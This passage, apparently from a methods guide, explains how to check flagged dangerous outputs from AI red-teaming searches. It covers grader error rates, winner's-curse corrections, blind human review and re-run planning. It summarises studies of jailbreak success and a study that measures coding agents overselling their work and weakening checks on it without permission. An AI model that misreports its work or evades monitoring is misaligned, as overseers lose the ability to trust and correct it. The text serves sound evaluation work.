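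Hu and Tang had similar trouble with precision. They estimated the persisting share from a run's own records, by subtracting the noise variance from the spread of the measured effects. With 16 questions, estimates from single runs had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21. On average, though, the correction brought the winners' measured lead to within 0.6 percentage points of their lead on new questions, compared with a gap of 5.0 points without it.

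The batch has to be random. The fifty top-scoring outputs have scores so close together that correlations within that group would come out too low. Nearly all of a random batch will be harmless, though, and a grader may be consistent on plain refusals but erratic on borderline texts. It therefore helps to re-grade some extra outputs from every part of the scale and plot the second grade against the first. Under the example's assumptions, the points scatter around a straight line with a slope of 0.49. If the line bends near the top, the formula is wrong for the high scores it is meant to correct.

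### When the top find is real

When true values and errors are both normally distributed, luck makes up the same proportion of a score's excess over the average at every score. With other distributions, the proportion changes as scores rise. The most extreme scores can be almost entirely real if the true values have the heavier tail, or almost entirely error if the errors do.

A danger score can be written as V + X, where V is the true danger and X is an independent error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, as the selection threshold rises, the average true danger of the cases scoring above it approaches the average for all cases if errors have a heavy tail and extreme values of V become rare sufficiently faster than extreme errors. A heavy tail here means that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them is nearly always huge by itself. Under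 these conditions, the highest-scoring outputs are about as dangerous as the rest on average, and their scores are high because of large errors. The paper studies how models learn from imperfect scores of quality, but the mathematics applies equally to scores of danger.

V and X are interchangeable in the sum, so the result also holds with the two swapped. If true danger has the heavy tail and errors have a sufficiently lighter one, the errors in the most extreme scores are on average no bigger than usual, and true danger accounts for almost all of those scores.

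In a search for dangerous outputs, true danger and grader error could both have heavy tails. Most outputs are harmless, but a few may be flagrantly bad. The grader may judge nearly all outputs sensibly but occasionally mistake a quoted threat for a real one.

We can add each pattern to the example. In the first version, two of the 10,000 outputs are so bad that the grader would give them 80 on average. In the second, all the outputs are ordinary, but the grader makes two one-off misreadings that each add 60 points. The top score will be around 85 in both versions, and the shrinkage formula predicts that it will fall to 52 on re-grading. The output instead gets about 80 in the first version and about 22 in the second.

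So a top score far above what the normal model allows means something unusual happened, but you can't tell from the score alone whether the AI model or the grader was responsible. Re-grading the output once will usually show which, as long as the grader doesn't repeat any misreading.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The scores of ordinary generated text looked roughly normal, though one of the two models gave less clear results on strings of random words and symbols. This is mildly reassuring, but they examined the scores as a whole instead of the errors alone, and they think real errors are probably not independent of quality. A score from 0 to 100 also can't strictly have a heavy tail, because it has a maximum. It can still behave as if it had one over the range that a search reaches,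 as it did in the two freak misreadings.

### Correcting a score when nobody can repeat it

Sometimes nobody can repeat the test, perhaps because the developer has withdrawn the model or because a report includes only scores. Statisticians have several ways to correct a selected score without a repeat, each of which relies on an assumption instead.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, studied business decisions in which analysts estimate the value of several options and choose the highest. They showed that the chosen option should disappoint on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. For example, if three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in value, because the highest estimate then often belongs to the best option. When the true values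 are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction.

Their Bayesian remedy is to write down a prior, which is a distribution of how valuable options of this kind usually are, update it with each estimate, and rank the options by the resulting averages. The shrinkage formula is the special case in which the prior and the noise are both normally distributed. Ranking this way can change the winner when some scores are noisier than others. In the running example, a text that scored 63 on a single reading has an expected long-run score of 41, while a text that averaged 55 over four readings has one of 48, so the second text is probably more dangerous.

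The accuracy of this correction depends on the prior. A normal prior fitted to mostly harmless outputs gives almost no probability to a true score of 80, so the correction would attribute much of such a text's high score to noise, even though the search was meant to find texts like it.

Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, examined a method that doesn't require a prior. If the noise is normal with a known variance σ², then

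expected true score = score + σ² × (slope of log p at that score)

where p is the density of all the observed scores, roughly a smoothed histogram. If the histogram falls steeply at 63, far more outputs score just below 63 than just above it, and an output with that score has more likely come up from below than down from above. The slope is then negative and the formula lowers the score. In the running example, it takes off 22 points when σ² is the grader's 64, which gives 41, the same as the shrinkage formula. But it can also follow a histogram with any other shape.

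Tweedie's formula needs plenty of data near the score it corrects, but data are sparse near a top score. With a single output at 85 and nothing else above 65, the estimated slope at 85 is little more than a guess. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, point out the same weakness in genetics, where other methods can do better for the largest effects because the tails are hard to estimate. The formula also assumes that the noise is normal. If the grader sometimes adds 60 points by mistake, the formula treats the resulting cluster of high scores as real danger and hardly corrects it.

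Geneticists often use another method, conditional likelihood, which needs only the score, the noise and the cut-off that the score had to pass. For a true score m, an observed score s, a cut-off c and noise with standard deviation σ, the likelihood is proportional to

φ((s − m)/σ) / (1 − Φ((c − m)/σ))

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. The numerator measures how well m fits the score, and the denominator is the chance that an output with true score m would pass the cut-off at all. The corrected score is the m that makes the ratio largest. (Geneticists use a two-sided version, since a genetic variant can raise or lower a trait.)

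The corrected score depends heavily on the cut-off. For a score of 63 and a grader with a standard deviation of 8, the corrected score is 62 if the cut-off was 50, 44 if it was 60, and about 0 if it was 62, which is far below the average harmless output. The method doesn't account for how common dangerous outputs are, so it can give an absurd answer when a score barely passes.

Forde and colleagues compared several corrections on simulated data and on data for height, body mass index and type 2 diabetes from UK Biobank, a large health database. The conditional likelihood methods tended to do poorly, while the others performed much more similarly to one another. Conditional likelihood methods also correct only for passing a threshold, not for coming first in a ranking, and a search that keeps its top fifty outputs has no fixed threshold to put into the formula.

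Sample splitting makes fewer assumptions, but the records must already contain at least two readings of each output. The tester can then choose the winner by the first reading and report the second, which is an unbiased estimate of that text's long-run score. In the running example, the reported score would be 41 on average. Choosing by the average of both readings would pick a higher-scoring text, with a long-run score of about 44. Splitting also can't remove an error that affects both readings.

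### Candidates with many scores each

Some searches compare attack methods or prompt templates by averaging each one's scores over hundreds of requests. The tester can use the individual scores to estimate how much luck helped the winner.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far the top score would fall on public leaderboards that rank AI models by their average score on a set of tasks. The method draws many smaller random sets of tasks from the full set and ranks the models again on each. It records how far each new winner's score on the small set exceeds its score on the full set, then scales the average excess to the size of the full set. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks with 173 entries, the method lowered the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and the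 two largest were on tests with only 50 tasks.

Xu and colleagues tested the method by choosing winners on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. For a danger search, though, the method covers only one of the three sources of spread described at the start of this section, luck in the choice of tasks. It takes the recorded answers and grades as given, so it doesn't account for how scores would change if the models answered again or the graders graded the same answers again.

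*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a method for searches that try many prompts to get better results from a model. When the search ends, the tester freezes the short list of candidates and takes a pool of questions the search never used. SIREN splits this pool randomly into two halves, uses the scores on one half to weight the candidates, and applies those weights to the scores on the other half to get an estimate. It averages the estimates from ten such splits. For a confidence interval, it randomly reweights the questions, which accounts for luck in both the weights and the final scores.

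Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam for AI models. They tested 176 combinations of the two subjects, eleven open models, two search methods and four budgets. The best candidate's score, which is what is usually reported, differed from their reference value by 1.85 percentage points on average, while SIREN's estimate differed by 0.24. SIREN also correctly identified whether the search had improved on the model's default prompt in 167 of the 176 cases, compared with 109 for the usual practice.

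This comparison favors SIREN because the reference value is the true performance of SIREN's own weighted mixture of candidates. The weights are nearly equal, since a candidate that gets 35% of the questions right receives only about 5% more weight than one that gets 30%. The mixture therefore performs much like the average candidate on the short list, and the best candidate may truly outperform it. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target, the usual practice was off by 0.22 points and SIREN by 0.24, and each was right about the default prompt in 165 cases.

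Their simulations make a stronger case for a correction. They gave all candidates the same true quality and tested them on 500 questions. With 50 candidates, the highest score was 4.29 points too high on average, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true score only 49% of the time. Intervals built around SIREN's estimate contained the true score about 95% of the time. As in Smith and Winkler's example, luck matters most when the candidates' true quality is similar.

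A tester could use SIREN to estimate how well a short list of attack prompts works on new requests, if someone has set such requests aside and run the prompts on them. SIREN can't correct the score of a single alarming transcript, because there is nothing to split. Its guarantees also treat the short list as fixed, so they don't cover the results of a new search.

No correction is best for every search. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared several in simulated experiments that choose the best of a few treatments. The uncorrected score estimated the winner's true value with the least bias when the treatments differed greatly. When they were similar, it was better to split the data, estimate in both directions and average the two results. Corrections can also make an estimate less precise while removing its bias. The choice of correction depends on how similar the outputs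 behind the top score are, which a tester with one top score and no repeats usually doesn't know.

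## Checking the recorded outputs with other graders and human readers

Because a flagged output is already recorded, the easiest way to check it is to have another grader or a person read it. This can remove most of the false flags before anyone re-runs prompts. How many it removes depends on how much the new reader's mistakes differ from the original grader's.

### What a second grader adds

In the running example, the original grader flagged nine dangerous outputs and about 1,000 harmless ones. Suppose the team passes them all to a second grader that flags 90% of dangerous outputs and 1% of harmless ones. If its mistakes are independent of the original grader's, it will flag about 8 of the dangerous outputs and 10 of the harmless ones, raising precision from 0.9% to about 45%. The second flag multiplies the odds that an output is dangerous by 0.9/0.01, or 90, from 1:111 to roughly 4:5.

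Now suppose that 30% of the harmless outputs that misled the original grader also mislead the new one. The new grader then keeps those 300 false flags and 1% of the other 700. About 8 real finds remain among some 315 candidates, a precision of 2.6%. Its flag multiplies the odds that a candidate is real by about 3 instead of 90, although the new grader's error rates on ordinary outputs are almost the same as before. If the same 300 outputs also mislead a third grader, adding it slightly lowers precision, because it removes hardly any false flags and misses a tenth of the real finds.

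The team needs to know how often the second grader flags harmless outputs that the original grader has already flagged. To measure this, the team can pick 100 of the outputs the original grader flagged at random, label them by hand, and run the second grader on the harmless ones, which will be nearly all of them. If it flags 30, the true rate is probably between 20% and 40%, which is a rough estimate but rules out the 1% the team might otherwise have assumed.

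### Why graders make the same mistakes

Language models from the same developer have usually learned from similar text and had similar training in what counts as harmful. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes how fresh sessions of the model Fable 5 reviewed an analysis by a model of the same family. They caught errors, including one that overturned a central claim, because the original analyst had read only part of the record. But the paper warns that models of one family "share priors" and could overlook the same violations, so a model from another developer, GLM-5.2, went through the 5,181 relevant passages again. Fresh sessions of the same model are more likely to catch slips than misjudgements that come from training.

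Graders from different developers can also react to the same surface features, such as alarming words, a confident tone or a numbered list of steps. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight graders on the same 1,040 answers to harmful requests. One of the researchers labelled every answer and found 48 harmful. All eight graders flagged the same ten answers, but the paper's counts imply that at least one of those ten was not among the 48. OpenAI's moderation tool, which scored each answer without seeing the request, wrongly flagged 34 answers from one model, 32 of which appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests to make bombs or other weapons.

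Other shared errors come from the question the graders are asked. An answer can comply with a harmful request and sound expert but still be wrong or useless. Every grader instructed to look only for compliance will flag it. The StrongREJECT paper, which introduces a jailbreak test, found that many apparently successful attacks were "empty", meaning that the model didn't refuse but gave an answer with little real content.

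Graders disagree more when they use different definitions. When asked to write fake news, one model in the comparison by Wan and colleagues produced an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two graders flagged the story for violence, while two others treated it as an obvious parody.

### How accurate graders are on labelled outputs

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four graders on 596 outputs that three people had each labelled. At least two of the three labelled about 270 of the outputs harmful. One grader was a classifier that the makers of HarmBench had trained to grade outputs. It caught 97% of the harmful outputs, and 84% of the outputs it flagged were harmful. The other three were small general-purpose language models given a short instruction. Between 81% and 94% of the outputs they flagged were harmful, but they caught only 6% to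 65% of the harmful outputs.

These precisions don't apply to a search for rare behaviour, because nearly half of Gao's outputs were harmful. The table shows both error rates, calculated from the published figures, and the precision each grader would have if only one output in 1,000 were dangerous.

| Grader | Tested by | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
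|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Gao | 97% | 16% | 84% | 0.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Gao | 65% | 13% | 81% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gao | 17% | 0.9% | 94% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Gao | 6% | 0.6% | 89% | 1.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | Wan and colleagues | 56% | 0.6% | 82% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Wan and colleagues | 94% | 2.0% | 69% | 4.4% |
| Matching of refusal phrases | Wan and colleagues | 85% | 2.7% | 60% | 3.0% |
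| OpenAI Moderation | Wan and colleagues | 27% | 4.5% | 22% | 0.6% |

All of these graders date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Error rates copied from a paper may not hold for other outputs, as the two rows for HarmBench's classifier show. In one test it caught 97% of harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 16% of harmless ones, while in the other it caught 56% and wrongly flagged 0.6%. The tests used different outputs and different human definitions of harm. In the test by Wan and colleagues, the classifier missed 16 harmful answers from one model, and 14 of those were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews.

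Papers also use the same names for different rates. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared its grader with the labels of two safety experts on 270 outputs and reported a "false positive rate" of 3.7%, which is the ten false flags divided by all 270 outputs. The formula for precision needs the ten divided by only the harmless outputs, of which there were about 75, and that rate is about 13%.

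The error rates also determine how informative a clean verdict is. When a second grader doesn't flag a candidate, the odds that it is dangerous are multiplied by (1 − t)/(1 − f), where t and f are that grader's true-positive and false-positive rates. For HarmBench's classifier in Gao's test, this factor is about 0.03, a strong reason to drop the candidate. For Qwen2.5-3B it is 0.95, which leaves the odds almost unchanged. A team that screened its flags with Qwen2.5-3B would discard 94% of the candidates that really are dangerous.

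### What happens when only the grader changes

Garak is a widely used free scanner that sends ready-made attacks to a model and reports how many succeed. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran it on three models and collected roughly 23,000 answers. They graded the same answers with Garak's own graders, which mostly search for fixed patterns in the text, and with the language model Grok 4.1. Garak's graders and Grok disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories. In six categories they disagreed on more than half, and in one on 97%.

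Another language model, GPT-5.2, then judged the answers in those 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Garak's graders agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok 89%, although Garak's graders agreed with it more often than Grok in four categories. A majority vote of Grok and two other language models reached 88%, so the extra graders didn't help. The comparison may overstate Grok's accuracy, since Grok could share some of GPT-5.2's mistakes. When one of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand, GPT-5.2 matched 93% of the labels, and ten of its 14 errors were false positives.

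The choice of grader can reverse a comparison between models. By Wan and colleagues' human labels, the same attack succeeded about equally often on Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%). HarmBench's classifier gave rates of 4.4% and 1.9%, which would make Llama 3 look safer, but OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which would make Llama 2 look safer.

Graders can agree often by chance if they give most outputs the same verdict. In *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026), three language models judged whether a weak model had failed on 45 difficult prompts, and each pair agreed on 80% to 87% of them. But each judge voted "fail" at least 90% of the time, and Khandelwal calculates that two of them would have agreed about 87% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was slightly below zero for every pair.

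In a search for rare behaviour, the imbalance is reversed, because graders pass nearly everything. The two independent graders in the running example would agree on about 98.5% of harmless outputs even though they would almost never flag the same one. It is more useful to measure how often graders agree on outputs that at least one of them flagged. Wan and colleagues' eight graders all passed 918 of the 1,040 answers, but they unanimously flagged only ten of the other 122. Even this measure doesn't show whether the graders are right, since the panel that Schwinn and colleagues tested was sometimes almost unanimous and mostly wrong.

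### Defects that survive every re-run

Repeating a test also repeats any systematic error in it. If a grader flags every answer that lacks a stock refusal phrase, and a prompt always makes the model change the subject without using one, the grader will wrongly flag all of the answers, even across a thousand re-samples.

In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) ran an automatic search for settings that would raise a small language model's score on a test about ageing. The search found an improvement that held up on fresh questions. An audit later showed that their software had been sending the model the correct answer along with each question. Fresh questions couldn't have exposed this, because the software sent the answers to those too.

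Xu and Chen then planted six known defects, one at a time, in tests of several models. They measured how much each defect distorted the result on one set of questions, then on a second set. In 9 of the 20 cases where a defect could have had a noticeable effect, the two distortions were clearly within five percentage points of each other. Four cases failed this test and seven were inconclusive. In seven of the nine successes, the design fixed the quantity they measured, so the other two are stronger evidence. In one of those two, a fault changed the answer key for about a fifth of the questions and lowered the measured accuracy by 9.7 points on the first set and 9.0 on the second. These tests measured accuracy, but a faulty danger grader would distort results in the same way.

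Three checks exposed the original fault: reading the inputs, counting how much text each call contained, and comparing the results with trivial strategies such as always giving the same answer. A team checking a danger grader can read exactly what the grader received for a few outputs, then run it on plainly harmless or plainly dangerous texts. Such checks can also raise false alarms, as one of Xu and Chen's did on all seven tests that had no planted defect. Repairs need checking as well. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) lists a series of faults in its own scoring software that would have changed its main findings, and one of them arose while the researchers were fixing the others.

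Forensic drug laboratories routinely deal with this problem by confirming a result with a different method. They first screen a urine sample with antibodies that bind to a class of drugs. The antibodies may also bind to similar molecules, so some cold remedies can give a positive result for amphetamines, and would do so again if the laboratory repeated the screen. The laboratory therefore tests another portion of the same sample by mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass and the fragments they break into. Even then, someone has to decide what the result means, because eating poppy seeds can leave morphine in the urine, which both methods can correctly detect.

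For an AI agent, a different method might mean checking the server's logs to see whether it deleted the files. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) compared a language model with fixed rules at finding planted faults in scientific data and results. Where both ran, every false flag came from the model. But the model also flagged, for the right reason, 18 of 28 faults in the data that the rules couldn't express and had missed.

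### How to organise human review

Many dangerous outputs leave no log to check, so people have to read them. Anthropic, for example, reviews Petri transcripts by hand before publishing any as case studies. Human readers also make mistakes, and they can repeat the grader's mistakes if they know its verdict.

The team should first write down what counts as dangerous. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on attacks against language models and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. A definition has to settle whether an answer counts because it does what the request asked, or only if it could also cause harm. Their own guideline varies by subject. For weapons and hacking, an answer that gives steps counts even if the steps wouldn't work. Fake news counts only if it could plausibly do harm, so the pirate story doesn't. They wrote the guideline after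 a trial round and finalised it before the real labelling began, so that a striking candidate couldn't lead them to change the definition. *ASSERT* (2026), a tool for building audits, takes the same approach. Researchers specify what counts as the behaviour, and the software builds and scores the test from that specification.

Readers shouldn't see the grader's score or explanation, the name of the model, or any sign of whether the search selected the output. Someone who knows that a text ranked first out of 200,000 will expect to find something wrong with it. After giving their verdicts, readers can look at the grader's explanation, because a grader can correctly flag an output but misdescribe what is wrong with it. In one part of *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, the model flagged 23 of 25 fabricated results but correctly described the fault in only 21.

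The pile should also include harmless outputs that resemble the candidates in subject, length and tone. Without them, readers soon learn that everything in the pile is suspect, and nobody can measure how often those readers raise false alarms. If a reader marks all of 36 harmless outputs as safe, their false-alarm rate is probably below about 8%. Including a few texts known to be dangerous shows how many real cases a reader misses. Gao gave two annotators a practice round of this kind, and they recognised 12 of 12 and 11 of 12 harmful texts.

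At least two people should read each output without conferring. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, two safety experts reached a kappa of 0.69, which is usually considered substantial agreement but still leaves a fair number of disagreements. The team needs to decide how to settle these before it starts. Suppose each reader catches 95% of dangerous outputs, wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and errs independently of the other. The table shows what would remain of the candidates from the running example.

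| Candidates before human review | One reader | Both readers must agree | Either reader is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 real, 10 false (independent graders) | 8 real, 0.5 false | 7 real, almost none false | 8 real, 1 false |
| 8 real, 307 false (graders that share errors) | 8 real, 15 false | 7 real, 1 false | 8 real, 30 false |

Both readers should agree before a report publicly claims that a model did something dangerous, but a positive verdict from either is enough to justify investigating an output further. A third reader can settle disagreements, but the report should still state how many there were. Readers can also share misconceptions, so the real number of false candidates is probably higher than the table shows.

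Some disputes need an expert. Wan and colleagues noticed that an annotator who could program could judge whether code would work, but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country's history as plausible. The need for an expert depends on what is being claimed about the output. An ordinary reader can usually tell that a model tried to explain how to make a poison, but a chemist or toxicologist has to judge whether the explanation would help a poisoner, because a confident answer with one wrong step may look just like a correct one.

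### How many flags survived in two large studies

Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) describes an audit of seven models against Claude's constitution, the 30,000-word document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The researchers split the constitution into 205 rules and used Claude Opus 4.5 to run and score Petri audits. They passed transcripts with high scores for bad behaviour to several copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, which compared each one with the constitution and voted on whether it showed a real violation. Borderline cases went to another round that required a yes or no. After these checks, 129 of the 310 flagged transcripts (42%) still counted as violations.

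The reviewer was itself a Claude model and might excuse behaviour that it shares. The counts give this some support. Flags against the five Claude models survived 35% of the time (65 of 184), compared with 51% (64 of 126) for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The gap could be partly because newer Claude models break the rules less often, so a larger share of the flags against them are false. Only 4 of 20 flags survived for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the older Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest share of its transcripts flagged of any model, and only 41% of those flags survived.

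When the researchers also tested models against OpenAI's published rules, with the same kind of review, flags against Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived about as often (11 of 30) as flags against OpenAI's models (73 of 182). This makes general favouritism less likely, though Claude may still read its own constitution in a way that suits its habits. The researchers spot-checked verdicts by hand, but a blind reading of a random sample by people, or by another company's model, would test the objection better.

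*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the AI research organisation Transluce, used models from two companies. It covered 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software, some from a public collection and some from the work of Transluce's own staff. The study looked for overselling, in which the agent describes its work as more complete or better tested than it is, and for monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens a check on its work without permission. Claude Opus 5 graded the sessions using long written rubrics with worked examples. The rubrics reserve "severe" for flagrant behaviour or serious consequences, and require the grader to answer no if the transcript leaves the severity in doubt.

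Before finalizing the rubrics, Transluce had GPT-5.6 Sol write the best case for innocence in each session flagged as severe and then decide whether the flag should stand. Staff read the disagreements and revised the rubrics. Transluce doesn't say how many flags this overturned, so the study can't be compared directly with the constitution audit. The final grader found monitor evasion in 14.7% of the public sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%, or about one evasion flag in eight. It found overselling in 34.7% and severe overselling in 1.8%, or about one overselling flag in nineteen.

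The grader rated roughly 95 of the 4,990 public sessions (1.9%) as severe monitor evasion, but this rate would mean little if the grader wrongly flagged innocent sessions just as often. Among 3,671 of Transluce's own sessions, which serve as a rough control, the rate rounded to 0.0%, so the grader must have raised very few false severe flags there. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would account for only about five of the severe flags in the public sessions. The control is imperfect because many sessions contain no review to evade, so the grader has little opportunity to make a mistake in them. One user, whose projects had detailed review rules, accounted for 41 of the severe cases.

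## Re-running a prompt whose dangerous output was real but rare

Suppose a team re-runs the prompt behind a flagged output ten times on the same model and gets ten harmless answers. The original flag may have been false, or the output may have been as dangerous as it looked but rare for that prompt. The team can check for a false flag by rereading the recorded output. To judge whether the output was rare, it needs to know how often a dangerous output fails to reappear in re-runs when nobody has made a mistake.

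### Why a lucky prompt tends to fail next time

Suppose a search tries many prompts once each, there are no grading errors, and the prompts produce dangerous output 1% of the time on average. How often the successful prompts will work on a second try depends on how much the rate varies between prompts. If every prompt has a rate of exactly 1%, a prompt that worked once has a 1% chance of working again. But if one prompt in 100 always works and the rest never do, a prompt that worked once will work every time.

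Real prompts probably fall in between. Statisticians often describe such cases with a Beta distribution, which covers quantities between 0 and 1. Its average is a/(a + b), where a and b are its two parameters, so Beta(0.1, 9.9) averages 1%. Under this distribution, about two thirds of prompts work less than once in 1,000 tries, and about one in 40 works more than 10% of the time.

The search doesn't keep a random sample of these prompts. A prompt with a rate of 10% is 100 times as likely to succeed on its only try as a prompt with a rate of 0.1%. To get the average rate of the successful prompts, we therefore have to weight each prompt by its own rate:

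expected rate after one success = (average of p²) / (average of p) = 0.001 / 0.01 = 10%

A shortcut is to update the Beta distribution directly, adding 1 to a for each success and 1 to b for each failure. One success turns Beta(0.1, 9.9) into Beta(1.1, 9.9), which has an average of 1.1/11, or 10%. The prompts that the search keeps are therefore ten times as dangerous as the average prompt, but they still produce no dangerous output nine times out of ten. This is the same shrinkage that affects top scores, except that here the measured rate starts at 100%.

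The first re-run fails with probability 9.9/11. Each failure adds 1 to b, so the next one fails with probability 10.9/12, and so on. The chance that ten re-runs all fail is

(9.9/11) × (10.9/12) × … × (18.9/20) ≈ 0.47

Nearly half of the real finds from this search would not reproduce even once in ten re-runs. If every successful prompt had a rate of exactly 10%, the figure would be 35%. It is higher because half of the successful prompts have rates below about 8%, some of them far below.

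*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a Beta distribution to model repeated attacks on AI models and derives the general formula for the chance that every try fails. But *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single Beta distribution didn't fit its measurements. Some requests worked on nearly every try, others worked only rarely, and a large share never worked in 100 tries, so the paper added a separate group for requests that never work.

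Adding a group of prompts that never work doesn't change the expected rate of a successful prompt, because those prompts can't produce a real find. Adding a group that nearly always works would raise that rate and make ten failures in a row more surprising. The 10% and 47% are therefore only illustrations. A team can estimate its own figures by re-running a random batch of its prompts several times each.

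### How many re-runs to plan

If a prompt produces the dangerous output with probability p, the chance that n independent re-runs all produce something else is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous output at least once, this has to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/p re-runs.

| Reproduction rate | Re-runs for a 95% chance of at least one success | Chance that ten re-runs all fail |
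|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 29 | 35% |
| 1% | 299 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99% |

The tester doesn't know the rate in advance, and planning for the average rate gives too few re-runs. The successful prompts in the Beta example have an average rate of 10%. If they all had that rate, 29 re-runs would give a 95% chance of at least one success, but it takes 142 because many of them have much lower rates.

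The rule of three, used earlier to bound a grader's false-positive rate, also applies to failed re-runs. If none of n re-runs produces the dangerous output, the 95% upper bound on the rate at which the prompt produces it is about 3/n. That is 3% after 100 failures and 0.1% after 3,000. The rule is rough for small n. After ten failures it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%, so the prompt may still work a quarter of the time.

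The original success shouldn't count towards the measured rate, since the team made the other ten tries only because of it. Counting it would give one success in eleven tries, or about 9%. In the Beta example, the expected rate after the ten failures is 1.1/21, or about 5%.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, at several settings for randomness. In 454 combinations of request and model, the model complied at least once. Larsen used the same 20 answers to estimate how many tries an attacker would need for each of these combinations, and the median was two. These estimates are probably about right for requests that often worked. But a request that worked at least once in 20 tries can't have a measured rate below 5%, so this method can never give an estimate above 20 tries, however rare the behaviour really is.

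Failures before the first success also matter. If the search in the Beta example had tried a prompt 100 times and succeeded once, the prompt's expected rate would be 1% instead of 10%, and ten re-runs would all fail 91% of the time. A team can't account for this unless the search recorded its failed attempts.

Re-running each prompt thousands of times takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues reduce the number of runs with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so the result estimates the original model's rate. For most requests, 1,000 of these samples gave about the same estimate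 as 10,000 ordinary ones. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can only reach through a company's servers.

### False flag or bad luck

Suppose a tester reads the original output and thinks it is equally likely to be a real find or a false flag. Assume that a falsely flagged prompt never produces anything dangerous, so ten re-runs are certain to fail to reproduce the danger. If the find was real and came from the search in the Beta example, all ten fail 47% of the time. By Bayes' rule, ten failures reduce the odds that the find was real from 1:1 to 0.47:1, which is a probability of 32%.

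| Re-runs, all failures | Chance of this if the find was real | Probability that it was real, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 32% | 81% |
| 30 | 22% | 18% | 66% |
| 100 | 7% | 7% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 5% |

Ten failures to reproduce a dangerous output are weak evidence that it wasn't real. A tester who was 90% sure beforehand that it was real, perhaps because two experts had read the output and agreed, should still be about 81% sure.

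Failed re-runs never completely rule out a real find, because a prompt with any rate above zero can produce one. They mainly rule out high rates. If a prompt works once in 10,000 tries, 1,000 re-runs will all fail 90% of the time, so they barely distinguish it from a prompt that never works. The lower rows of the table therefore depend heavily on how many prompts the Beta distribution assumes have extremely low rates, and nobody can check that with a few hundred re-runs.

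Re-running a prompt is a better way to measure how often it produces dangerous output than to detect that the original output was wrongly flagged. The tester should therefore base the 50% or 90% on a careful reading of the original output, and read it again if the re-runs don't reproduce the dangerous behavior.

Flagged re-runs can mislead too, because the grader may repeat its original mistake or make a new one. They therefore need the same human review as the original output.

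### How often real finds have reproduced

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, took prompts that had once produced a harmful output and sent each to the same model 100 more times. On average, the prompts produced harmful outputs in 14.9% of repeats on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with four other models in between.

Newer open models also produce dangerous outputs that a single try would miss. Angell and colleagues sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, without randomness. When it answered each one 10,000 times with ordinary randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, a newer model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

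An automated grader made these judgements, and with 10,000 answers per request, even very rare grading errors matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 at random, about 63% of requests with only harmless answers would get at least one flag. The Olmo result shows that the grader was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, where it wrongly flagged no more than about one in 50,000 if its errors were spread evenly. The same error rate would explain only about 18 percentage points of Llama's 74%. However, the grader may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, so grading errors could still explain some of the difference between the models.

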